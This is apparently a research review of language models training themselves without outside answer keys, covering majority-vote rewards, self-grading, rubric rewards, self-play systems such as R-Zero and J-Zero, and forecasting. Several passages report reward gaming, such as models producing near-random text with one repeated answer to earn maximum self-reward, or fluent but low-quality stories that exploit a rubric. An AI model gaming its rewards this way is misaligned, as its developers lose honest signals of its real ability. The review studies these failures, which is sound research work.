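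But as Branwen pointed out, a growing number of theorems isn't necessarily progress, since many may be worthless. Chen and Li propose favoring a more diverse set of theorems, because conjecturers in real experiments drift toward artificially complicated ones. Diversity can keep the system from repeating itself, but a diverse set may still contain few theorems worth proving. Bailey and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their system a list of targets. Without such a list, the model would have to identify worthwhile problems itself.

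## What happens when the model's own verdict is the only reward

The self-play loops above still used Python or Lean to check answers. In a closed loop, the model must check them itself. Researchers have tested closed loops mostly on math and logic questions with known answers, so they can measure real progress without giving the model any outside feedback.

### Rewarding agreement

A model can grade its own answers by majority vote. It answers the same question many times, and software treats the most common final answer as correct. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise. This method needs no answer key, but it relies on the most common answer being right more often than a single answer, as it was for R1-Zero.

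Suppose a model answers a question 10 times and gives the correct answer, 42, six times. The average reward is 0.6, so GRPO's simplest rule gives each of those six answers an advantage of +0.4 and each of the other four −0.6. This makes the model more likely to answer 42.

Now suppose the right answer is 36. The model gives it 3 times, answers 40 once, and answers 42 the other 6 times. Each 42 gets +0.4, and each 36 gets −0.6. The rewards are the same as before, so the model again becomes more likely to answer 42. If training continues on that question alone, the majority grows. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that the probability of the likeliest answer approaches 1, whether or not it is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gets a larger share of the vote each round, and proposes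 using an outside tool to break it.

If training on one question didn't affect the others, rewarding a model for its most common answer would cap its score. Say the model is right half the time on average, and its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions. Training would make it always right on those 70% and always wrong on the rest, so its score would rise from 50% to 70% and stop. This is the sharpening that Huang and colleagues described, with votes in place of probabilities.

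### Gains without an answer key

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a test's questions before it takes the test, using the majority vote among the model's own answers in place of the correct ones. For each question, the vote was taken over 64 answers, and the model trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

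Random rewards had also raised this model's MATH-500 score, so the votes may not explain all of the gain. Llama 3.1 is better evidence because random rewards seldom help Llama models. The 8-billion-parameter version's score rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 and from 4.6% to 10.0% on the AIME.

Accuracy also rose above the apparent limit set by the model's original majority vote. Before training, the most common of 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of the MATH-500 problems. After training, a single answer was right more often than that, and voting raised the score to 85.2%, so the model had learned to solve some problems on which its majority had been wrong.

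Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this to what they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on the AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match the wrong majority answer, and so they correctly earned 0. But the 92% figure makes the rewards look better than they are. Suppose two answers out of 10 share a mistake, one is right, and the other seven are wrong in different ways. Seven of the 10 rewards are correct, but training reinforces only the two answers that share a mistake.

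Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a more convincing explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A model uses the same weights for every question, and each update combines the training signals from a whole batch. They found that a question's own signal accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch. In the first batch of one training run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

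Training on majority votes works if the errors don't all push the weights the same way. When B updates are added together, the part they share grows in proportion to B, while the unrelated parts grow only in proportion to about √B, so the shared part dominates in a large enough batch. The right answers to different math problems have something in common, such as careful reasoning, but the wrong majorities that Wilson and colleagues measured had no more in common than random rewards did. Across five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within measurement precision.

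They also reversed 30% of the true verdicts at random, which weakened the update but didn't change its direction. When they instead reversed about the same share according to length, marking long right answers wrong and short wrong answers right, the update pointed away from the correct direction. Gupta and Joshi drew the same distinction between random and systematic errors for automatic checkers. A closed loop can therefore tolerate many random errors, but not a systematic error that affects many verdicts.

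Even so, the model trained on true answers improved more. Over 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500, with 64 answers per problem, rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote rewards and to 84.5% with true answers. The errors in successive updates were also slightly correlated and built up slightly faster than expected by chance. These short runs on one Qwen model show that a closed loop can start well, but they don't show what happens with longer training.

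### From improvement to collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the loop for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems it hadn't trained on. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the training sets, it matched a copy trained with true answers.

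The third set was the 17,398 harder problems used in DAPO. At first, accuracy rose as fast as it did in training with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training with true answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply. At the same point, the reward that the model gave itself rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. When every answer is the same, every vote is unanimous and every answer earns a reward of 1, so solving the problems would earn no more.

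A model that trains on only a few questions is less likely to collapse. On the 30 AIME problems, the model soon settled on one answer to each and stopped learning, because there was no disagreement left to remove. With thousands of new questions, some disagreement always remains, and the model can remove all of it by giving every question the same answer.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to stop training at the peak, which they found by holding back 1% of the problems with their true answers. The second was to take all the votes from the original model. This kept training stable and gave about the same accuracy, but the judge never improves, and its improvement was supposed to make the loop self-sustaining. The last was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which greatly delayed the collapse. The model could choose these problems itself, by how strongly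 its answers agreed.

Rewards for confidence, such as the probability that a model assigns to its own words, have the same problem as voting. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of reward and found that performance rose and then fell with every method. The timing of the fall depended mainly on the model and much less on the details of training. The paper also shows mathematically that all these rewards strengthen the model's existing preferences. Training therefore spreads the habits behind the model's best answers if it is usually right when it is confident, but spreads its mistakes if it is often confident and wrong.

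Training also changes the relationship between a model's confidence and its correctness, which is a problem for a long-running loop. A model that has learned to give every question the same answer is completely confident, but its confidence no longer indicates whether the answer is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a formal way to determine when such pseudo-labels are reliable.

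He and colleagues had more success when they asked the model to verify answers to problems that are easier to check than to solve. Performance kept improving without the usual fall, but they call this evidence preliminary.

### When the model also writes the questions

R-Zero, a self-play system from 2025, adds a proposer to the majority-vote loop. According to He and colleagues, the proposer gets the highest reward for questions that leave the solver about 50% confident, and it loses reward for repeating itself. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), a follow-up that reused R-Zero's code, reports that the solver's reward dropped sharply whenever a new batch of questions arrived, so the proposer was making the questions harder.

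Harder questions also make the votes less reliable. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) tracked a similar loop over seven rounds. In samples of 200 of the proposer's questions, the majority vote matched the human-verified answer 83% of the time in the first round and 65% in the fifth. The solver's average math score peaked at 69.5% in the third round and fell to 68.0% by the seventh. A version that recorded why the solver had failed and used this to choose what to practice did better, reaching 72.3% in the fifth round before slipping to 71.4%.

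These declines are much gentler than the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw, but they expose a conflict in the design. When half the solver's answers agree, the shared answer may be right or wrong, and the proposer earns the same reward either way. Absolute Zero could distinguish the two cases by running the code. This loop has no such check, so rewarding the proposer for usefully difficult questions pushes it toward questions that the loop can't grade.

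### Self-grading on logic puzzles

Voting is a crude form of judgment because the model never examines its answers. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Zhenting Qi and colleagues at Google had models read and judge their own solutions, then compared the results with those from training on true answers.

The study used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, and her statement that he is a knave would have to be true. That is a contradiction, so Bob is a knave, and Ann, who told the truth, is a knight. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

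The model received puzzles without solutions. It wrote eight answers to each and judged every answer 16 times. The software counted an answer as right if at least 60% of the verdicts were favorable and as wrong if at most 40% were, and it discarded the rest. It then trained the model to prefer the answers counted as right to those counted as wrong. In most runs, the training puzzles had two or three people, while the test puzzles had up to eight. The table shows the test scores of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters.

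| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One self-graded round | 40.7% |
| One self-graded round in which the model revised rejected answers | 42.2% |
| Three self-graded rounds | 44.1% |
| Two self-graded rounds, the second on puzzles with four or five people | 44.8% |
| One round with true answers | 46.6% |
| One self-graded round, then one with true answers | 53.2% |
| Two rounds with true answers, the second on puzzles with four or five people | 53.3% |

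One self-graded round captured 62% of the gain from one round with true answers. The first three self-graded rounds added 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points, so each gain was about 0.3 times the one before. If that ratio held, the earlier formula for the total gain would limit the score to about 45%, however many rounds followed. The ratio is a rough estimate, since the third gain was smaller than the variation between test runs. The model also needed some outside help to reach 44.1% in the third round, because the researchers tried four cutoffs for accepting an answer and reported the best. With the other three, the model scored lower than it had after two rounds.

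The order of training mattered too. When the second round used true answers and harder puzzles, the model reached 53.3% whether the first round had used true answers or its own verdicts. When the first round used true answers and the second was self-graded, it reached at most 48.0%. Self-grading was a good substitute for true answers on the easy puzzles but a poor one on the harder ones, which a model would need to train on to keep improving.

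The model's judgment improved along with its answers, as advocates of self-grading expect. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, it initially accepted 52% of the right ones and 42% of the wrong ones. After a self-graded round, it accepted 62% of the right ones and 18% of the wrong ones. But when the model had 32 tries at each puzzle, it solved 78.0% of them before training and 78.8% after three rounds. Training had made it better at choosing among solutions it could already find, but hardly any better at finding new ones.

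Results varied widely between models. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma accepted 32% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so its verdicts contained almost no information. Its score rose only from 7.8% to 8.4% with the best cutoff and fell with the others. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 17.3% to 19.4%, but it reached 30.6% with true answers.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma came closest to the score it reached with outside checks. It started at 47.5% and reached 51.1% by judging its own answers. When it also criticized and revised the answers it rejected, it reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% with true answers. Revision can help by finding solutions the model missed on its first try, but it can also introduce errors. In a sample of 100 puzzles, one round of revision by the 4-billion-parameter model corrected 27 wrong answers and made 12 right ones wrong.

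The 12-billion-parameter result is the best evidence here that larger models might not need outside checks. However, it covers only one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model improved further with a second round of true answers. After that round it scored 53.3%, slightly above the self-graded 12-billion-parameter model.

The gains also shrank when Qi and colleagues switched to more varied reasoning problems, including proofs and science questions. After self-graded training on 20,000 examples, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on math problems that involve tables, but it didn't improve on grade-school math. Doubling the number of examples brought little further gain and lowered some scores.

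### Checking the questions instead of the answers

The puzzles all had definite solutions because the researchers had generated them with software. A model that writes its own tasks can write some that have no right answer. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether excluding such tasks is enough.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in a loop like Absolute Zero's, but only on deduction tasks, in which the solver predicts a program's output. A filter like Absolute Zero's admitted a program to training only if it ran and printed the same output twice.

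The researchers rewarded the solver in one of two ways. The first compared its prediction with the program's real output. The second was similar to a majority vote and gave each answer a reward equal to the share of the group's answers that matched it. If 12 of 16 answers matched, each of the 12 received 0.75. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed, judged against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed. The researchers repeated the experiment with a simple artificial language in which every valid program produces a single whole number. Before training, the model scored about 14% on the Python task and 53% on the artificial language.

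| Proposer judged by | Solver judged by | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Artificial language, filter on | Artificial language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| Real output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Its own claim | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |
| Its own claim | Real output | Not tested | 0.6% | Not tested | 58% |

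A solver that learned only from agreement did almost as well as one that learned from real outputs, as long as the filter was on. Without the filter, every Python run fell to nearly zero, even when the solver learned from real outputs.

In the Python runs without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on arbitrary details, such as the order in which Python listed the members of a set. The solver then learned nothing useful from rewards based on the real output. This couldn't happen in the artificial language, where solvers that learned from real outputs stayed close to their starting score.

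Solvers that learned from agreement got worse in both languages because they reached a false consensus. The easiest way to raise the reward was for all 16 answers to match, whether or not they were right. Once they matched, nothing in the training corrected wrong answers. Within about 200 steps on the Python task, the solver was giving itself nearly the maximum reward while getting almost everything wrong. Bad tasks earned higher rewards than good ones, since agreement is easiest to reach when no answer is correct, so low rewards didn't limit their influence.

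Giving the proposer access to real outputs sped up the collapse in Python. Pu and colleagues think this proposer wrote cleaner, more regular programs, on which the solver could settle into a false consensus sooner, but this explanation is uncertain. In the artificial language, the run with access to real outputs ended at 38%, compared with 18% for the run without it.

In a further test, the filter leaked, admitting a fixed share of the programs it should have rejected. A 5% leak from the start barely changed accuracy on the Python task, which went from 67.4% to 66.8%. But the gap between the solver's own reward and its true accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44 during training, which was a warning sign. Accuracy was still 65.1% with a 20% leak, but only 0.4% with a 40% leak. In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 500, that model scored 48.1%, compared with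 68.6% for one whose filter had stayed strict. It isn't clear why a late leak should do more harm than an early one, and this comparison is too small to settle the question.

These results suggest that a loop may need an outside check on which tasks enter training more than on each answer. Checking only the tasks would take much less work wherever it is easier to confirm that a question has a definite answer than to find the answer. It took no less work in this experiment, because running the program to test it also reveals its output.

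Well-formed questions aren't always enough. Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed when trained on a curated set in which every problem had a definite answer. Those problems were hard, and training on the easiest third was much safer, so difficulty may explain part of the difference. Pu and colleagues also penalized their model for drifting from its original behavior, with a penalty set ten times as high as the one Shafayat's team used. That penalty, as well as the filter, may have contributed to their success.

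The filter also didn't make improvement self-sustaining. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs qualified for the training pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had used up the older ones. Letting a small number of unqualified programs through didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest periodically adding tasks from outside instead.

They tested one model with 4 billion parameters on two narrow tasks, and the other experiments used models with at most 32 billion. Frontier models make fewer mistakes and may judge their answers better, as the larger Gemma did. But Lu and colleagues found that newer reasoning models gain very little from checking their own work, and the mistakes that remain in a strong model may be the ones it makes consistently. None of these experiments shows which effect would be stronger at a larger scale.

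Voting also only works when software can check whether two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers or program outputs, but two good essays or research plans may share almost no sentences.

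## Tasks whose answers cannot be checked quickly

Software can't take a majority vote among essays or research plans, so a training loop for such work needs a judge that reads each one. How well a judge can evaluate the work depends on why it is hard to check.

Some answers depend on facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning. For example, it has to remember or look up the final score of a basketball game played in 2013. Other answers take a long time to check. A trial takes five years to show whether a drug prevents heart attacks over that period. Still others are a matter of preference, so two experienced editors can disagree about which of two short stories is better without either being mistaken.

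Finally, some work is too long to inspect in full. The design of a large bridge might contain 1,000 calculations, each easy to check. If each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%, and a reader who samples a few pages will probably miss any error. A research proposal can have all four problems.

### Recalling and recognizing facts

Facts are easier to study than the other cases because researchers can control what a model reads. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) used 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. To test recall, they asked for the cure. To test recognition, they proposed a right or wrong cure and asked whether it was correct, so guessing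 would score 50%.

In every model, recognition developed before recall. For a time, a model could confirm the cure well above chance but could rarely name it. Further training usually closed this gap, though not in one of the smaller models. The gap reopened when the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. Recall collapsed, while recognition declined gradually and settled at a higher level.

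In another experiment, the researchers rewrote the training sentences to give a new answer. The models then named only the new answer but confirmed both as correct, because they had not been trained on any sentence stating that the old one was false. A model with this tendency would approve outdated answers when used as a judge.

Davidson and colleagues found the same stages when they asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 about stock index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognize many of the oldest and least reported facts. They could recognize but not recall facts with somewhat more coverage, and could both recognize and recall recent, widely reported ones. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of the right scores it was shown and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

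By the earlier formula for filtered answers, a judge this good would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. That estimate is probably too high for a model judging its own guesses. The researchers made their wrong scores by randomly changing real ones, whereas a model's own wrong guesses are scores it already rates as plausible.

A model that has never read a fact usually can't recall it or recognize it as true. It can check a number's factors by multiplying them, but it can't calculate the result of a lottery draw. Only a trace left by the training text could make it rate the true numbers as more likely than false ones. Without that trace, the model accepts right and wrong candidates equally often, so filtering them adds nothing. Recognition can work with a weaker trace than recall, since the model only has to choose between yes and no instead of producing the whole answer. General knowledge can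 also rule out an absurd candidate, such as a professional basketball score of 12 to 9, but it can't decide between two likely scores.

This may explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that those models had seen the facts often enough to both recall and recognize them. Facts that the models had never learned would also show no gap, so the two cases would look the same in an average over many questions.

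A self-training loop could therefore teach a model to recall facts that it only recognizes, including some it has partly forgotten, but the gains would end once the model could recall everything it recognizes. Raising the models' reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to recall or to overall recognition. A second model isn't a fully independent check either, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini were each right about more than 90% of the stock index prices but were both wrong more than twice as often as expected by chance.

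*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models use written feedback, similarly concludes that a model's criticism of its own work can't identify knowledge the model lacks, while search results and other tool output can. This kind of outside check is quick and easy for recorded facts, but it can't help with facts that nobody has recorded.

### Scoring with a rubric

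A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good answer. It turns one vague judgment into several narrower ones, much as Schaul proposed many narrow games in place of a universal judge. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each medical or scientific question its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. In one version of their method, a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

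(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight: 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional, and 0.9 if it is about avoiding a common error. Suppose a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind. An answer that meets every criterion except the important one scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76.

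The researchers had more success when they showed the judge the whole rubric and asked it for a single score from 1 to 10. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that scores answers against criteria written by physicians.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score without a rubric | 23.9% |
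| Judge's score after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a model without access to reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubric from people | 34.8% |
| Rubric from a model with access to reference answers | 35.9% |

About two-thirds of the improvement from the first row to the last came without reference answers. This is encouraging for self-grading, since a model may be able to write useful criteria for questions it can't answer well. But stronger OpenAI models, not the solver, wrote these rubrics, and another OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, applied them. GPT-4o-mini also scored the tests in the main experiments, so some of the gain there may come from learning that judge's scoring biases.

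A solver can also exploit a rubric. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models trained on open-ended writing without a verifier tend to produce fluent but low-quality text. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues saw this happen with a fixed rubric for short stories in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026). The reward climbed steadily, but the stories didn't consistently get better. When they trained models on one criterion at a time, such as a coherent plot, performance on that criterion kept improving, but the stories' overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

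They therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest one counted for half the reward, and the earlier ones shared the other half. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. It compared each story with seven others written for the same prompt, and the story's reward on each criterion was the share of comparisons it won. Not every story can win all its comparisons, so the rewards can't all rise to the maximum as ordinary scores can.

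The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons, compared with the 25% expected by chance. AI judges also preferred the trained model, but less consistently. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the trained model's stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but when it scored stories separately, it gave them a slightly lower average mark than the original model's.

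This is good evidence that a model can learn from its own judgments of writing, at least when people write the criteria. The judge never improved, however, and much of the benefit came from comparing stories instead of scoring them. On one fiction benchmark, the full method beat the starting model 73.9% of the time, and comparing stories using a fixed rubric did so 69.6% of the time.

Motwani and colleagues suggest a way to extend their method to work that is too long to judge as a whole. For a research report, the judge would first compare only the sources the model gathered, then the synthesis of those sources, and finally the complete report. They haven't tested this yet.

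### Learning without a judge

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does not use a judge. A proposer writes a question and a hint, and a solver answers once without the hint and once with it. Training then makes the solver more likely to give the answer it gave with the hint when it has no hint.

The proposer's reward depends on how much the hint changes the solver's view of its unaided answer. For each token in that answer, software calculates

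log(probability without the hint / probability with the hint)

and averages the results. If the hint lowers a typical token's probability from 0.5 to 0.4, the value is about 0.22. A high value suggests that the question was difficult and the hint informative, but it measures only change. A misleading hint could also make the original answer look less likely. The researchers trained the solver only on the half of the pairs with the smaller shifts, partly because larger shifts were more likely to come from hints that gave the answer away.

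The gains were small. Over two rounds, the average of seven test scores rose from 34.0% to 35.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 42.8% to 43.9% for a Llama model of the same size. On AlpacaEval, a test of general assistance in which a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the Llama model's score rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, but the Qwen model's fell from 8.9% to 8.5%.

### J-Zero

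*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) kept the judge and trained it along with the proposer and solver. A frozen judge limits progress because it can't learn to make finer distinctions. For example, if it can tell poor answers from good ones but not good from excellent, it will give about the same score to all the solver's answers once they are all good. GRPO subtracts the average score, so the solver then has little left to learn from.

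Chu and colleagues used pairs of answers in which they could expect one to be better because of how the models had produced it, since a judge that chose its own training examples could reinforce its own errors. In one kind of pair, the solver and the proposer answer the same question, and the solver's answer counts as better because only the solver has trained to answer well. In the other kind, the proposer divides a question into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's single-pass answer, as in Christiano's amplification. These pairs are meant to show the judge work slightly beyond the solver's current level.

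The judge gives each answer a score s. A standard formula converts the scores of two answers into the probability that the first is better:

1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the judge to raise this probability for the answer that should be better.

The expected order of the answers was often wrong at first. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. In the first round, Claude agreed with the expected order for 87.9% of the solver–proposer pairs but only 21.1% of the pairs with a combined answer, because the solver wasn't yet good enough at the separate parts. The judge trained on equal numbers of both, so only about 55% of its first training pairs were in the right order by Claude's standard. From the fourth round, Claude preferred most of the combined answers, and its agreement on these pairs later reached 70–80%.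 Its agreement on the solver–proposer pairs meanwhile fell to about 66%, as the questions became hard for both models.

The table shows the best average scores that each method reached with Qwen3-4B-Base. The checkable tests cover math, general reasoning and following exact instructions.

| Method | Checkable tests | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
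| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero gained 9.5 points on checkable tests and 11.2 on open-ended ones, and it was still improving in the tenth and final round. R-Zero and G-Zero peaked in the second round and then declined. A version of J-Zero with a frozen judge kept pace with the full version for about three rounds and then leveled off, as expected from the argument about its limits. The full version's judge also improved on an independent test, mainly on pairs in which the worse answer had the more elaborate style.

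These are the most encouraging results so far for the idea that judge and solver can improve together. But J-Zero's judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, a separate 8-billion-parameter model already trained on a large collection of preference data, so the system isn't a closed loop that started from nothing. With this judge frozen, the system still made about 80% of the full gain on checkable tests and 60% on open-ended ones. Much of its lead over R-Zero and G-Zero therefore came from the judge it started with.

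AI models also scored the open-ended tests. A Qwen model judged AlpacaEval and a set of difficult requests, while a Gemma model judged creative writing. The AlpacaEval score rose from 6.2 to 28.6, which accounted for two-thirds of the average gain. Chu and colleagues report no human ratings to confirm that rise, and given the evidence of self-preference, a Qwen judge may favor a Qwen solver's style.

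Results also varied by model. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 7.9 points on checkable tests and 10.2 on open-ended ones, but a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 1.9 and 0.4. The ten-round run was fairly short, with 150 training steps for the solver. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the majority-vote loop improved for 400 to 600 steps before it collapsed. Steps in different experiments aren't equivalent, but J-Zero hasn't yet run long enough to rule out a similar decline.

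### Whether skills carry over

The loop might not need to grade open-ended work if practice on checkable tasks also made the model better at open-ended ones. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies practiced on math problems and others on ordinary chat requests. The rewards came from either an answer key or a reward model, which is a model trained on human preferences to score answers. The last two columns of the table show results on open-ended tests scored by an AI judge.

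| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval (coding) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math with an answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math with a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Math practice improved open-ended answers a great deal, but on AlpacaEval it achieved only 45% of the gain from chat practice with an answer key and 53% with a reward model. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, still fell short of chat practice, scoring 30.3. The gap also remained when a different AI judge scored the answers and when the researchers used a larger model.

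Skills carried over more fully from chat to math than from math to chat. The model trained on chat requests without an answer key nearly matched the math-trained model on MATH-500 and coding, but it scored lower on the harder AIME problems (11.7% compared with 14.3%).

Carryover would probably be weaker in a long-running loop than in these experiments. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised the coding score from 58.5% to 83.5%. The model is unlikely to have learned that much programming from ordinary requests, so the training must mostly have drawn out abilities it already had. Training can draw out those abilities only once, so later rounds would have to build new ones.

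The self-play experiments gave conflicting results on whether math practice improves performance on other tasks. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with R-Zero, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 10.4% to 14.9%, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 8.9% to 8.0%. The share of prompts on which it followed every instruction exactly also fell, from 43.1% to 37.6%. When Chu and colleagues trained the same model with R-Zero, its AlpacaEval score rose from 12.9% to 18.4%, and the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction exactly rose from 46.4% to 50.5%. The teams used different training settings and different judges, either of which could explain the conflict.

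A good starting judge may explain much of J-Zero's improvement in math. Yin and colleagues used the reward model that J-Zero's judge started from, but kept it frozen. With it, one ordinary training run on existing chat requests brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 79.2% on MATH-500. J-Zero reached 79.8% after ten rounds, though the two teams' tests differed slightly.

Developers can combine different kinds of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment in which answer keys for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better together than either did alone.

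### Forecasting

AI can do well at forecasting, a task whose answers arrive late. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, people and AI systems estimate the chances of future events and wait weeks or months for the results. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

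The win was part of a wider pattern. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems already held five of the top ten places on August 20. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer, and the summer gap is well within the range of chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

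Each result arrives late and is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 70%. A common scoring rule counts the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and penalizes each forecaster by the squared difference between forecast and result. The better forecaster's average advantage is only 0.01 per question, while luck typically moves the gap between their scores by about 0.1. The advantage would reach twice its standard error only after nearly 400 such questions.

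Forecasting therefore lacks both the speed and the low noise that Wei considers important for training, yet AI nearly caught up with professionals in about a year. One possible reason is that developers can use old questions. A model whose training data ends in January can forecast a March event that has already happened, and software can score the forecast immediately. Better general reasoning may also have helped, and de Neufville says AI systems now reason through questions like skilled human forecasters. The tournament results can't show how much each contributed, and neither explanation requires a model to grade its own forecasts.

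Training on old questions avoids the wait for results only where similar events have already happened. There are no old questions to practice on about the effects of a technology that nobody has built. A loop that had to wait for new results would be very slow. The Cup's fall season runs from August 28, 2026 to January 1, 2027 (Metaculus, 2026), so a system that trained once after each season of that length would complete about three rounds a year.

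## Whether AI research can be graded automatically

AlphaZero became better at chess than any human, but it never got better at designing chess programs. DeepMind's researchers wrote its training algorithm and Google's engineers designed its chips, and neither the algorithm nor the chips changed as it played. A language model that improves only at mathematics would be in a similar position. Its improvement becomes recursive only if it also gets better at making AI models, and it can train itself on that work only if the work can be graded.

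Some parts of AI research are very easy to grade. A programmer who rewrites code to run faster can time it within seconds. To test a new training method, a researcher has to train a small model with it, which may take hours. A full-scale training run, which shows whether the method also works on a leading model, can take months. The choice of what to work on may take years to judge, and often nobody finds out whether it was right, because nobody pursues the alternatives. The table uses illustrative times to show how many ideas a loop could grade by testing them one at a time.

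| Part of AI research | What the grade measures | Time per verdict | Verdicts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster code | Running time and correct output | 10 seconds | 3.2 million |
| Training methods, tried on a small model | Benchmark scores | 3 hours | 2,900 |
| Full-scale training runs | Benchmark scores and usefulness | 3 months | 4 |
| Choice of direction | Whether later progress bears it out | 3 years, if ever | 0.3 |

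At these rates, running the 16 attempts in the earlier GRPO example one after another would take less than three minutes if the task were to speed up code, and four years if each attempt required a full-scale training run. A company with enough computing power can run many tests at once. It can also replace a slow test with a quick one, such as trying a method on a small model instead of a large one, but automatic grading is then useful only to the extent that the quick test predicts the result of the slow one.

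### Faster code

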